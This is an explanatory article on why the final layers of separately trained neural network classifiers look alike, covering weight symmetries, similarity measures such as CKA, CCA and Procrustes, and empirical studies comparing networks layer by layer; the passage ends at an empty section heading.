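# Why the Final Layers of Separately Trained Networks Look Alike, and What That Shows About Their Representations

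## What is compared: features, output weights and predictions

A neural network classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of classes. It works in layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers from the layer below into a new list, and the last list holds one score per class. The numbers that govern these steps, called weights, start out random. A training algorithm then adjusts them little by little until the network labels most of its training examples correctly.

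Training such a network twice from different random starts produces two different sets of weights, but the two networks tend to reach about the same accuracy and often resemble each other in other ways near the output. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked whether networks that perform equally well have learned largely the same features or quite different ones that work equally well. The answer depends on what one compares. "The last layers are similar" can mean that the two networks compute similar features just before the output, attach similar weights to those features, or end with similar scores for the classes.

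### The parts of a classifier

Write $h(x)$ for the penultimate features of an input $x$. This is the vector of $d$ activations in the last hidden layer, one for each unit (or "neuron") of that layer. The output layer, also known as the classification head, multiplies the features by a matrix $W$ and adds a vector of biases $b$:

$$z(x) = W\,h(x) + b$$

The entries of $z(x)$ are the logits, the raw class scores. With $K$ classes, $W$ has $K$ rows, and row $w_k$ is the weight vector of class $k$. The logit of that class is $w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$, which is large when the features point in the direction of $w_k$. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

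$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The network predicts the class with the highest logit. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log p_y(x)$ over the training examples, where $y$ is the label of $x$.

The cleanest comparison uses a seed pair: two networks with the same architecture (the number, size and type of their layers), loss, training data and labels. They differ only in their initial weights and the order of their training examples. Some studies relax these conditions. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) also compares two image network designs, ResNet20 and VGG16, and compares networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. The networks in the second comparison are trained on different lists of classes.

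### Three ways for last layers to be similar

To compare features, a researcher feeds the same $n$ inputs to both networks and stacks the resulting features into two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input and one column per unit. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), calls this representational similarity. Comparing output weights requires no inputs, only the two weight matrices $W$ and $W'$. Comparing outputs, which the survey calls functional similarity, can be as coarse as comparing accuracy or as fine as comparing every logit.

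How finely predictions are compared matters. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports on 20 pairs of networks with different training histories that then went through the same final phase of training. Sixteen pairs reached matching accuracy within 10,000 updates. At that point, the two networks in a pair still disagreed on 3.06% of their predictions on average, and a score measuring the difference their histories had left in the hidden layers was still clearly above zero, at 0.139. After the full 10,000 updates, the two groups averaged 98.6% and 98.5% accuracy, and the disagreement was 2.74%. Networks with equal accuracy can therefore give different answers to individual inputs and rely on different features to produce them.

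Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two networks give different outputs, their hidden features must differ at some layer, unless the difference lies entirely in the final layer. Networks with the same outputs can still have different features.

### Why classes line up and units do not

If two units in a hidden layer are swapped, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, the network still computes the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists this among many changes to the weights that have no effect on what a network does. The units in a layer of 64 can be ordered in 64 factorial ways, and nothing in the training data or the loss favours one ordering over another. Unit 17 in one network therefore has no particular connection with unit 17 in another.

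The output layer, which produces the logits, is the only layer whose coordinates the task fixes. If class 3 is "cat", the loss penalises every network that fails to raise logit 3 for a picture of a cat, so logit 3 is the cat score in all of them. We can therefore meaningfully subtract one network's probabilities from another's without aligning them first.

Evidence suggests that the hidden units of separately trained networks differ in more than their order, and that reordering them would not match them one to one. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, found the best reordering for pairs of separately trained ResNet20 networks and measured how well the matched units agreed. Agreement was far from perfect and stayed nearly constant as they widened the networks by a factor of up to 32. Except in the narrowest networks, two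 untrained networks matched better than two trained ones.

Separately trained networks tend slightly toward the same axes, but this tendency is much too weak to give them a common list of units. Khosla and Williams contrast an "arbitrary basis hypothesis", in which networks share a geometry but have randomly rotated axes, with a "convergent basis hypothesis", in which individual units come to respond alike. They found that the axes of image networks align more than chance would predict, across architectures and datasets. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for language models in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They matched each unit of one model to the best-correlated unit of another on part of a set of 627 sentences, then tested the matches on the rest. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after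 a random rotation. The difference is tiny, but the models' own axes gave the higher correlation in all twelve pairs of models.

### How features and output weights can trade places

The output weights have a further problem, which would remain even if the order of the units were known. Let $A$ be any invertible $d \times d$ matrix. Replace the features $h(x)$ by $A\,h(x)$, and the output matrix $W$ by $W A^{-1}$. The new logits are

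$$(W A^{-1})(A\,h(x)) + b = W\,h(x) + b$$

which are the old logits, for every input. If $A$ doubles the activation of one unit, the corresponding column of $W$ shrinks by half. If $A$ rotates the features, every entry of the new matrix becomes a mixture of old entries. The predictions stay exactly where they were.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, describe two more freedoms of this kind. Adding a constant vector $t$ to all features changes nothing if the bias becomes $b - Wt$. And adding the same vector $c$ to the weight vector of every class raises all the logits of an input by the same amount, $c \cdot h(x)$, which cancels in the softmax. (For the same reason it is best to subtract the mean from each input's logits before comparing them across networks.)

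A classifier with 64 penultimate units and ten classes has 640 output weights, while $A$ has 4,096 entries. As long as there are no more classes than units, a suitable $A$ can turn any output matrix with linearly independent rows into any other such matrix. Comparing $W$ with $W'$ entry by entry therefore doesn't show whether two networks classify in the same way, since output weights have meaning only together with the features they multiply. Lee and Kondor also prove a converse of the identity. Under certain conditions, two networks with equal logits must have features that are linear transformations of each other.

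So far this section has covered only the output layer. The layers below it must also be able to produce $A\,h(x)$, which leaves a much narrower choice of $A$. Many image networks apply a function called ReLU, which sets each unit's activation to zero if it is negative. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, show that the only invertible linear maps that can be moved from one side of a ReLU to the other are reorderings of the units combined with positive rescaling. They tested this on a small trained image network by transforming one hidden layer, freezing the network up to that layer, and retraining the rest for 50 epochs (passes through the training data). Accuracy fell significantly more with a random rotation than with a random reordering and rescaling. Brown and colleagues also rotated and froze one layer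 after another, and the resulting errors were about as high as with layers of random, untrained weights.

Unlike hidden layers in general, the penultimate features can be rotated freely, because only a linear map follows them and a linear map can undo any invertible $A$.

### Four measures and what each one ignores

A useful measure of feature similarity has to ignore differences that do not matter, such as the order of the units. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *SVCCA*. They trained two small networks on a toy problem and plotted the activity of the most active penultimate units over the whole dataset. The two networks' units looked quite different, but after linear alignment of the two layers, the leading directions were almost identical up to sign.

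*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) sorts the available measures into those that explicitly align two feature spaces and those that compare the structure inside each. The four below are the most widely used here. All four first subtract the mean from each column of $X$ and $Y$, so they ignore constant shifts. In the formulas, $\lVert M \rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and $\lVert M \rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values.

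Linear CKA (centered kernel alignment) comes from Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \; \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

$XX^\top$ is a table of dot products between the first network's representations of every pair of inputs, and $YY^\top$ is the same table for the second network. CKA treats the two tables as long vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which equals 1 when the tables are proportional. CKA therefore doesn't require matching individual units between the networks, and it doesn't change when either network's features are rotated or uniformly rescaled.

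Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for one direction in each feature space such that the projections of the inputs onto the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. That correlation is $\rho_1$. It then looks for the next best pair of directions, uncorrelated with the pair before, and so on, up to the number of units $p$ in the smaller layer. Mean CCA is the average:

$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \rho_i$$

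It equals 1 when the two representations are invertible linear transformations of each other, so it ignores stretching as well as rotation. A direction along which the inputs barely vary counts for as much as one that separates all the classes. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, argue that this makes the plain mean too low, since trained networks do not rely on all their dimensions and the rest is largely noise. Their remedy is projection-weighted CCA:

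$$\rho_{PW} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j \lvert \langle h_i, x_j \rangle \rvert$$

Here $x_j$ is the column of activations of unit $j$ in the first network, and $h_i$ holds the projections of the inputs onto that network's $i$-th canonical direction, scaled to unit length. Directions that account for more of the original activations get more weight. The weights come from $X$ alone, so swapping the two networks can change the score. Rotating $X$ can also change it. The order of the units cannot affect the score, because the sum runs over all of them, although Klabunde and colleagues list the measure as sensitive to that order.

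Procrustes alignment rotates or reflects one set of features until it lies as close as possible to the other. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, use the squared distance that remains:

$$\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert XQ - Y \rVert_F^2 = \lVert X \rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y \rVert_F^2 - 2\,\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_*$$

They first scale each matrix to Frobenius norm 1, after which the distance runs from 0, a perfect match, to 2.

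| Measure | Order of units | Rotation | Overall scale | Unequal stretching of directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | ignored | ignored | ignored | changes the score |
| Mean CCA | ignored | ignored | ignored | ignored |
| Projection-weighted CCA | ignored | can change the score if applied to $X$ | ignored | can change the score if applied to $X$ |
| Procrustes (scaled features) | ignored | ignored | ignored | changes the score |

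Researchers disagree about whether a measure should ignore stretching. Morcos and colleagues favour measures that do, because the next layer usually applies a linear map, which could reverse the stretch. Kornblith and colleagues agree that the next layer could do this, but they don't think measures should therefore ignore stretching. In practice, when a layer has at least as many units as there are test inputs, any measure that ignores all invertible linear maps gives the same score to every representation of full rank. They also argue from the way networks learn. With the usual random initial weights, applying a fixed rotation to the activations does not change the distribution of training runs, but stretching them does, because gradient descent learns faster along high-variance directions. The high-variance directions also recur across trained networks, so their scale seems to carry information.

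Both positions are reasonable for the final layer because they concern different questions. Mean CCA ignores exactly the differences that a linear output layer can undo, so it suits the question of whether two sets of features could support the same predictions. CKA and Procrustes alignment are stricter because they also test whether training gave the features the same shape.

In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) measured how far apart the final features of pairs of independently trained networks remained after the best possible alignment, as a fraction of the diameter of the feature space. For two ResNet-18 image networks, the error was 0.382 when they allowed only a reordering of units, 0.206 with rotation and overall scaling, and 0.175 with any linear map. For two Pythia-160M language models, the corresponding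 errors were 0.219, 0.150 and 0.131. Allowing rotation and scaling accounts for most of the improvement, but some error remains even with the best linear map.

### An example by hand

Suppose two networks, A and B, each have two penultimate units, and a researcher shows both of them two cats and two dogs. The features, with their means already subtracted, are these:

| Input | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 |
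|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Cat 2 | 1 | −1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Dog 1 | −1 | 1 | −1.41 | 0 |
| Dog 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |

Network B's features are network A's features rotated by 45 degrees. Unit 1 of A separates cats from dogs, but no single unit of B does, because each is zero for one cat and one dog. Every unit of A has a correlation of 0.71 or −0.71 with every unit of B, so reordering the units cannot make the two networks match.

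Let A's weight vectors be (1, 0) for "cat" and (−1, 0) for "dog", with no bias. The rotated counterparts in B are (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, −0.71). For the first cat, A's cat logit is 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1, and B's is 0.71 × 0 + 0.71 × 1.41 = 1. The dog logit is −1 in both, so softmax gives "cat" a probability of 0.88 in each network. The two networks' predictions are also identical for the other three inputs, even though their weights look different.

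CKA is 1 because the dot products between the inputs' features are the same in both networks. The dot product is 2 for each input with itself, −2 for the first cat with the second dog and for the second cat with the first dog, and 0 for every other pair. In the formula, $X^\top X$ and $Y^\top Y$ both have Frobenius norm $4\sqrt{2}$, and the squared entries of $Y^\top X$ add up to 32, so CKA is 32/32 = 1. Mean CCA and projection-weighted CCA are also 1, and the Procrustes distance is 0.

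A third network, C, has the same features as A, except that unit 1 is multiplied by three. Its output weights on that unit are a third of A's, so its predictions are again the same. Both versions of CCA still give 1 for A against C, but CKA drops to 0.78 and the squared Procrustes distance rises to 0.21.

Finally, if we swap the two weight vectors in B, it labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat. B's features haven't changed, so their CKA with A's is still 1. The CKA between the two networks' logits is also 1, even though the networks now disagree about every input. Klabunde and colleagues warn against using such measures on outputs because they don't depend on the order of the columns, and so can't distinguish one class from another.

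Networks' outputs can agree simply because the networks were trained on the same labels. Morcos and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with randomly shuffled labels, using the same shuffle for each network. The networks could only memorise these labels, and since they all memorised the same ones, their softmax outputs on the training images were nearly identical. The shared labels also influence the penultimate features of every network, though less directly, since the loss depends on those features only through $W h(x) + b$. Similarity at the end of a network might therefore reflect what networks learn, or it might result from training them all to reproduce the same answers.

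## Layer-by-layer measurements of separately trained networks

Comparing two separately trained networks at every layer, on the same inputs, shows how their similarity changes from input to output and can reveal whether the final layers are unusual. Researchers have made such comparisons since 2015. Most found that similarity is highest near the input and lower in later layers, and some also found that it rises again near the output. The studies are hard to compare because they stop at different layers. Several leave out the logits, and the earliest stops before the penultimate features.

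### The first measurements, 2015 to 2019

*Convergent Learning* compared four slightly modified copies of AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers (which scan the image with small filters) followed by three fully connected layers. All four learned to classify ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, starting from different random weights. Their accuracies were between 58.65% and 58.84%. The researchers recorded every unit's activations over ImageNet's validation images. For each unit, they then searched the same layer of a second network for the unit with the highest correlation.

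In the first convolutional layer, 17% of units had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third and 92% in the fourth, then fell to 75% in the fifth. The paper describes the first and fifth layers as the best matched and those between them as more difficult, but this overstates the match in the fifth layer, where most units had no counterpart above the threshold.

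The researchers also predicted each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, which allows for features spread over several units. The lowest prediction errors they reached in layers one to five were 0.162, 0.337, 0.383, 0.423 and 0.436. The error rises at every layer, so this test shows no recovery at the fifth, although the researchers warn that their fitting procedure may have worked badly in the upper three layers. Three more layers lie between the fifth convolutional layer and the output scores, so neither result is direct evidence about the penultimate features.

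Raghu and colleagues used a method called SVCCA to compare two copies of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 from different initial weights. SVCCA keeps enough of each layer's highest-variance directions to cover 99% of its variance, then averages the canonical correlations between the two reduced layers. The first and last layers were similar, and the middle layers less so. This is the earliest evidence that similarity rises toward the output, but it comes from a single architecture, and the last layers include the logits, which training on the same labels directly makes similar. When they compared a convolutional network with a ResNet (a design in which blocks of layers add their output to their input), similarity fell steadily from the lower layers to the higher ones, but that comparison covered only the convolutional part of the networks.

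Kornblith and colleagues first tested the similarity measures. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer network on CIFAR-10. Leaving out the logits, they then used each measure to find, for each layer of one copy, the most similar layer in another. A good measure should match layers at the same position. Linear CKA did so in 99.3% of cases, linear regression in 45.4%, the better of two SVCCA variants in 15.1% and mean CCA in 1.4%.

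The 99.3% figure is a success rate for finding the corresponding layer, so it doesn't measure how similar the layers are. Corresponding layers could be only moderately alike and still be matched correctly, as long as all other layers were less alike.

They also compared ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 with ten trained on CIFAR-100 and found similar representations in the early layers but not in the later ones. Similarity to untrained networks was much lower, so even the similarity between early layers requires training. Wider networks were more similar to each other, with CKA approaching 1, but later layers needed more width to become as similar as early ones.

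They also asked which directions in the feature space account for a high CKA score. They took the main directions of variation in one network's table of dot products between examples and checked whether the other network's table had the same effect on them. It did so only for the directions with the most variance. In the penultimate layer, which had 64 units, there were about ten of these shared directions, and CIFAR-10 has ten classes. (The match is approximate, since the means of ten classes span at most nine dimensions once the overall mean is subtracted.)

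The two networks seem to share more than the separation between classes. Kornblith and colleagues also computed CKA separately for the images of each class, in a related architecture, and the average was similar to the CKA over all images. This is compatible with the earlier finding because images of the same class can differ along the directions that separate the classes. For example, a cat that looks rather like a dog can sit closer to the dogs in both networks.

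### Falling similarity in later studies

In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) provide the broadest evidence against a general rise in similarity. They trained pairs of networks with different random seeds for each of four convolutional architectures (ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19), on ImageNet and again on CIFAR-100. At each layer, they aligned the two networks in three ways: with any linear map, with a rotation or reflection (Procrustes alignment), and with a reordering of units. They scored similarity as the correlation between the aligned activations, averaged over five splits of the data.

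All three scores were highest in the earliest layers and declined with depth. Kapoor and colleagues found the same pattern in a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and combines information across them, and in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet without labels. Allowing any linear map raised the scores only modestly above Procrustes, so a rotation accounts for most of the difference between two networks that a linear map can remove.

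Kapoor and colleagues found that deep layers were still clearly related, with alignment above 0.5, although the reordering score fell to about 0.2 in the worst-matched layers. Their method may have lowered the scores. For each filter in a convolutional layer, they used only the activation at the centre of the image, so features that are slightly shifted in one network would count as different. The trend was the same when they used a random position instead. They reported no scores for logits, so the downward trend applies only to features.

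Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, had already found a similar decline with a method from neuroscience. They trained ten copies of a nine-layer network, All-CNN-C, on CIFAR-10. The copies saw the training examples in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. For each layer of each copy, they measured the distance between the activations for every pair of 1,000 test images, which gives 499,500 distances. They then correlated the distances from two networks and squared the result to get the share of variance the two sets have in common, which they call representational consistency.

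Consistency fell with depth to 44% in the last layer of All-CNN-C and to 71% in the last layer of a second, seven-layer design. The networks differed about as much as networks trained on entirely separate sets of images from the same classes.

The 44% is surprising because the last layer of All-CNN-C has ten feature maps, as many as there are classes, so it is closer to a set of class scores than to penultimate features. However, this figure was measured with correlation distance, which ignores the overall strength of the activations. With Euclidean distance, consistency was 74%.

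The pattern was different in AlexNet, where consistency fell to 62% in the first fully connected layer and then recovered to 84% in the penultimate layer. Mehrer and colleagues trained ten copies of the network on ImageNet and tested them on images from the ten CIFAR-10 categories. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, may partly explain the difference. The AlexNet copies used it and the main All-CNN-C copies did not. Adding dropout to All-CNN-C raised consistency in its last layer from 44% to as much as 64.7%.

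The declines in similarity described so far all come from networks of the same or similar design. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Raghu, Unterthiner and others used CKA to compare convolutional networks with vision transformers in 2021, the early layers diverged and the later ones converged. High similarity near the input therefore seems to depend partly on the two networks processing the image in the same way.

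### Class centres agree better than individual images

Mehrer and colleagues also looked for the source of the differences. The training objective rewards a network for separating the classes, but it does little to determine how the classes are arranged relative to each other or where an individual cat image falls among the other cat images, so either could vary between networks.

To tell these apart, they averaged the activations for each class and compared the distances between the ten averages. In the last layer of All-CNN-C, consistency was 88% for the class averages and 44% for individual images. With Euclidean distance, the figures were 95% and 74%. Averaging alone doesn't explain the gap, because averages of randomly chosen groups of images were significantly less consistent than the class averages. For pairs of images from the same class, consistency fell with depth about as much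 as it did for all pairs.

Separately trained networks therefore tend to place the same classes close together, but they are less consistent in how they arrange the images within each class. Dropout raised the overall score partly because it pulled the images of each class closer to their centre, and the centres were already consistent across networks. At the highest dropout rate, 0.8, the centres became less consistent and the overall score fell.

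This also helps explain why measures can disagree about the final layers. A score that depends mainly on the large distances between classes will be high, while one that gives weight to the many small differences within classes will be lower. In All-CNN-C, the layers that separated the classes best were the least consistent across copies, with a correlation of −0.92 between class separation and consistency.

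### Untrained networks and unfamiliar images

Two untrained networks already resemble each other near the input, where their layers compute simple, nearly linear functions of the same image. They resemble each other less in deeper layers, as the effects of their different random weights accumulate. Training can therefore contribute a lot to similarity in deep layers even when the similarity score falls with depth.

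Kapoor and colleagues compared trained seed pairs with untrained ones and found that training raised average Procrustes alignment by 145% in the first half of the network and by 494% in the second half. These percentages are relative to different starting points, so the half with the larger percentage gain can still have the lower final score. For example, if untrained networks scored 0.35 in the first half and 0.10 in the second (invented numbers), training would raise those scores to 0.86 and 0.59. Both halves would gain about half a point, and the second would still be less aligned.

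Training can therefore increase similarity by the largest factor in the deep layers, even though these layers remain the least similar in trained networks. If a study reports only the gain over untrained networks, the networks will seem to converge most in their final layers.

Agreement in the deep layers also depends on the images. Kapoor and colleagues tested their ImageNet networks on 17 altered image sets, including sketches, silhouettes, images with added noise, and photographs with the texture of one object and the shape of another. Alignment stayed about as high as on ordinary photographs in the early layers but dropped in the deep layers, most of all on the image sets that the networks classified worst. This link between alignment and accuracy grew stronger with depth.

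So penultimate features are most similar for the kind of image the networks were trained on. Two networks that represent ordinary photographs of dogs similarly may represent a silhouette of a dog quite differently. One would expect this if training makes the deep layers similar only on the inputs it covers, though these tests don't separate the effect of the images from the effect of their labels.

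### Does solving a hard task make networks alike?

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed a popular explanation for similar networks, called the contravariance principle. According to this principle, a network of a given size has fewer ways to solve a harder task, so any two solutions should be more alike. On this view, networks grow similar because they approach the same small set of good solutions.

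Kapoor and colleagues compared networks after each of the first ten epochs and found that most of the alignment arose within the first, long before accuracy peaked. Accuracy kept improving for many epochs afterward, with little further gain in alignment. To check whether two networks looked alike merely because they were passing through the same stages together, they also compared partly trained networks with a fully trained one. Alignment again rose most sharply in the first epoch. They conclude that the images, the architecture and early training do more to make networks alike than the final solution does.

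Mehrer and colleagues' results are even less favourable to the principle. The last layers of their All-CNN-C networks were highly consistent after one epoch, then became less alike as training continued and test accuracy improved. The correlation between consistency and test accuracy was −0.91.

Early convergence shows that networks can become similar before they solve the task well, but not that they would become similar without the task. Labels influence the weights from the first update, and one epoch of ImageNet contains about 1.3 million labelled images. The ResNet50 trained without labels is better evidence that labels aren't necessary, since its alignment also appeared mostly in the first epoch. But that network had a training task of its own, and the result doesn't show how much labels contribute when they are present. Kapoor and colleagues note that they didn't track changes within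 the first epoch, and that their measures might miss later changes that matter for the task.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turn the principle into theorems. They define the difficulty of a task at layer $\ell$ as $m_\ell(\varepsilon)$, the smallest number of units that must do real nonlinear work in that layer if a network of the given architecture is to reach a loss of at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose that two networks agree up to a linear map and a shift in two successive layers, measured just before the nonlinear function. If the units on which the task relies satisfy certain conditions, then at least a fraction

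$$\frac{m_\ell(\varepsilon)}{d_\ell}$$

of the first network's $d_\ell$ units in the lower of these layers must match single units in the second network, up to scale. The reason is easiest to see with ReLU. Each unit creates a kink in the network's function at the point where its input crosses zero. A linear map can't remove a kink, so if the two networks still agree after the ReLU, their kinks must lie in the same places.

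A second theorem concerns the whole network. If two networks agree up to a linear map at their last layer, and neither has redundant units, then they must also agree at the layer below, and so on downward. The theorem allows for exceptions, but only in a vanishingly small set of possible weights. Since real networks never agree exactly, Yamins and Nayebi also give an approximate version. Of the $d_r$ units in layer $r$, the fraction that fail to match to an accuracy of at least $\theta$ is no more than

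$$\frac{1}{d_r}\left(\frac{e_s \cdot L_r L_{r+1} \cdots L_{s-1}}{1-\theta}\right)^2$$

where $e_s$ is the mismatch at the last layer $s$, which must be small for the result to apply, and $L_\ell$ limits how much a mismatch can grow from layer $\ell+1$ to layer $\ell$.

This guarantee starts at the output and can weaken with every layer toward the input, because each layer adds a factor to the formula. Measured similarity, however, is highest near the input. The theorem doesn't explain this pattern, but it doesn't contradict it either, because the formula describes only the worst case and both networks receive the same images, which keeps their first layers close.

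*Contravariance Theory* offers little reply to the timing argument. Its main text doesn't address the first-epoch result, and Yamins and Nayebi leave the effect of learning dynamics on their theorems to future work. The main text cites the layer-by-layer results of Kapoor and colleagues as support and disputes only their finding that separately trained vision transformers have no axes in common. Yamins and Nayebi object that the test used the residual stream, the running total to which each block of a transformer adds its output, where their theory predicts no shared axes. They expect shared axes inside the blocks.

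The theorems concern networks that have already solved the task, so findings about when networks become alike during training cannot refute them. Those findings do count against the further claim that task difficulty makes real networks become alike during training. Whether the theorems apply to real networks depends on whether those networks have redundant units, which Yamins and Nayebi name as an open question.

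Thobani and colleagues also reproduced the finding that, in separately trained copies of an AlexNet-like network, one copy's activations predict another's much better just before each nonlinear function than just after it. Prediction improved again after the next linear step. The output layer is a linear step with no ReLU after it, so if this pattern continues to the end of the network, the logits should agree better across copies than the penultimate features they are computed from.

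### Agreement in predictions

Predictions are easier to compare than features because no alignment is necessary. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, followed the predictions of many networks over the whole of training. For an image $x$ with label $y$, they computed the share of $N$ networks that classified it correctly after $e$ epochs:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[f_i^e(x) = y\right]$$

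If the networks made their errors independently, the share of networks that classify a given image correctly would cluster around their average accuracy. For example, 27 independent networks with 75% accuracy would all be right about the same image only 0.04% of the time. The researchers trained 27 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet and found that their errors were not independent. Before training, about one network in a thousand was right about any given image, as chance predicts. After a few epochs, either nearly all the networks were right or nearly all were wrong about most images. As accuracy improved, images moved from the second group to the first.

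The networks also tended to give the same wrong answers. For each image, Hacohen and colleagues counted how many networks chose the most popular label, correct or not. This number too was far higher than it would be if the networks made their errors independently.

Networks rarely unlearn an image once they classify it correctly, so these results mean that they learn images in a similar order. The order was much the same for networks trained on different random portions of the data, and it was also similar across architectures. Stronger networks first learned the images that weaker ones learned, then learned more. The same pattern appeared in every real dataset tested, including a set of programming questions that a text classifier had to sort into 20 languages.

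The shared order in which images are learned seems to require both neural networks and natural data with meaningful labels. To test whether some images are easier for any learning method, Hacohen and colleagues trained AdaBoost, an older method that combines many weak classifiers, on the same data. Its order correlated only weakly with that of the networks. The shared order disappeared when networks learned certain artificial image sets, or real images with shuffled labels.

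Like deep features, predictions agree less on unfamiliar inputs. The 27 networks agreed most on ImageNet's own test images, and agreed less as the images became less natural and less like the training data. Even on images of random pixels, they agreed more than they would have by guessing randomly.

Two networks can choose the same label for most images even if the strength of the evidence for those labels varies differently from image to image, because a network's label depends only on which class score is highest. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* compares networks image by image on decisions decoded from their internal representations. Networks trained on the same dataset were only moderately correlated by this measure, and not significantly more than two monkeys were. Earlier work on shared errors had found networks to be more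 consistent with each other than humans are. Networks from the same family, with similar designs and training, were much more alike than networks from different families.

### Which claims the measurements support

Whether the last layers count as especially similar depends on what they are compared with. They could be more similar than the same layers in untrained networks, more similar than the middle layers, or the most similar in the whole network.

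| Claim | Penultimate features and nearby layers | Logits and predictions |
|---|---|---|
| More similar than in untrained networks | Yes. Kapoor and colleagues found the largest relative gains in the deep layers. | Yes for predictions, which agree only by chance before training (Hacohen and colleagues). These studies give no such comparison for logits. |
| More similar than the middle layers | It depends on the network. Mehrer and colleagues found a recovery in AlexNet, while Kapoor and colleagues found a decline with depth. | Mixed. The last layers, logits included, were more similar in the network of Raghu and colleagues, but the ten-map last layer of All-CNN-C was the least consistent of all. |
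| Most similar in the network | No, for networks of the same design. The earliest layers score higher. | Unsettled. Kornblith and colleagues left logits out of their layer-matching test, and Kapoor and colleagues report no scores for them. |

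## Experiments that change the labels, the loss or the data

Two networks in a seed pair share their labels, loss, images and architecture, so any of these could explain a high similarity score. Researchers can find out which ones matter by varying one at a time and checking which layers change. In most such experiments, the early layers hardly change and the last few change a great deal.

### Same answers from different features

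Morcos and colleagues trained five networks with eleven convolutional layers on the true CIFAR-10 labels and five more on shuffled labels. All ten ended with almost no training loss. At each layer, the researchers computed the projection-weighted CCA distance between pairs of networks, $1-\rho_{PW}$, which is 0 for a perfect match.

In the early layers, all pairs were about equally similar, whatever their labels. In the later hidden layers, networks with true labels were much closer to each other than networks with shuffled labels were to each other. Surprisingly, two networks that had memorised the same 50,000 shuffled labels were about as far apart in these layers as a network with shuffled labels and one with true labels, even though the labels in the second pair agreed only by chance.

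Within each group, the networks' softmax outputs agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On test images, the networks trained on true labels still gave similar outputs, but the memorising networks did not.

Networks trained on the same shuffled labels are the clearest case of output agreement without shared features, because we know that the agreement comes from memorising those labels. A shuffled label is unrelated to what the picture shows, so a network can reproduce it from any detail that sets the picture apart, and networks with different starting weights use different details. Test images have no memorised answer, so the outputs depend on those details and no longer match. Google Research's *How Can Neural Network Similarity Help Us Understand Training and Generalization?* (2018), a blog post about the paper, suggests that there are many ways to memorise the training data but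 fewer ways to learn solutions that generalise.

The features of the memorising networks must all still separate the ten classes just before the output, because the output layer is linear. This separation takes at most nine directions. The last convolutional layer has 512 filters, so the networks can share those nine directions and differ in most of the others.

Networks trained on true labels grew more alike over the last two layers when similarity was measured with projection weighting, but not when it was measured with plain mean CCA, which weights all directions equally. If the softmax counts as one of those two layers, the rise involves only one hidden layer. Even with projection weighting, the distance between the networks' later hidden layers remained well above zero.

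### Width, learning rate and test accuracy

Morcos and colleagues also varied the width of their networks, from a quarter to seven times the standard number of filters, and trained five networks at each width. Wider networks were more alike, with the distance between them falling from about 0.47 to 0.28, and more accurate on test images. The correlation between distance and test accuracy was −0.96. Since the researchers computed the distances on training images, they suggest that the similarity between networks trained from different seeds could predict test accuracy without test data.

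The experiment used only one architecture and one dataset, which is limited evidence for so broad a conclusion. Width changed both similarity and accuracy, so their correlation doesn't show that similarity predicts accuracy among networks of equal width. In Mehrer and colleagues' fixed-width networks, similarity fell as accuracy rose during training. Width does seem to affect similarity through training, since in untrained networks extra width lowered the distance only from about 0.67 to 0.63.

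The settings of the training algorithm matter too. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks with the same architecture on the true labels, using different learning rates (the size of each weight update). They compared the eighth layer of every pair and found five clusters, which corresponded to the learning rates. One cluster was very different from the other four, although all the networks reached similar training loss. Networks with the same architecture, images, labels and loss function can therefore learn features that differ by more than the usual variation between seeds.

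### Fewer and broader classes

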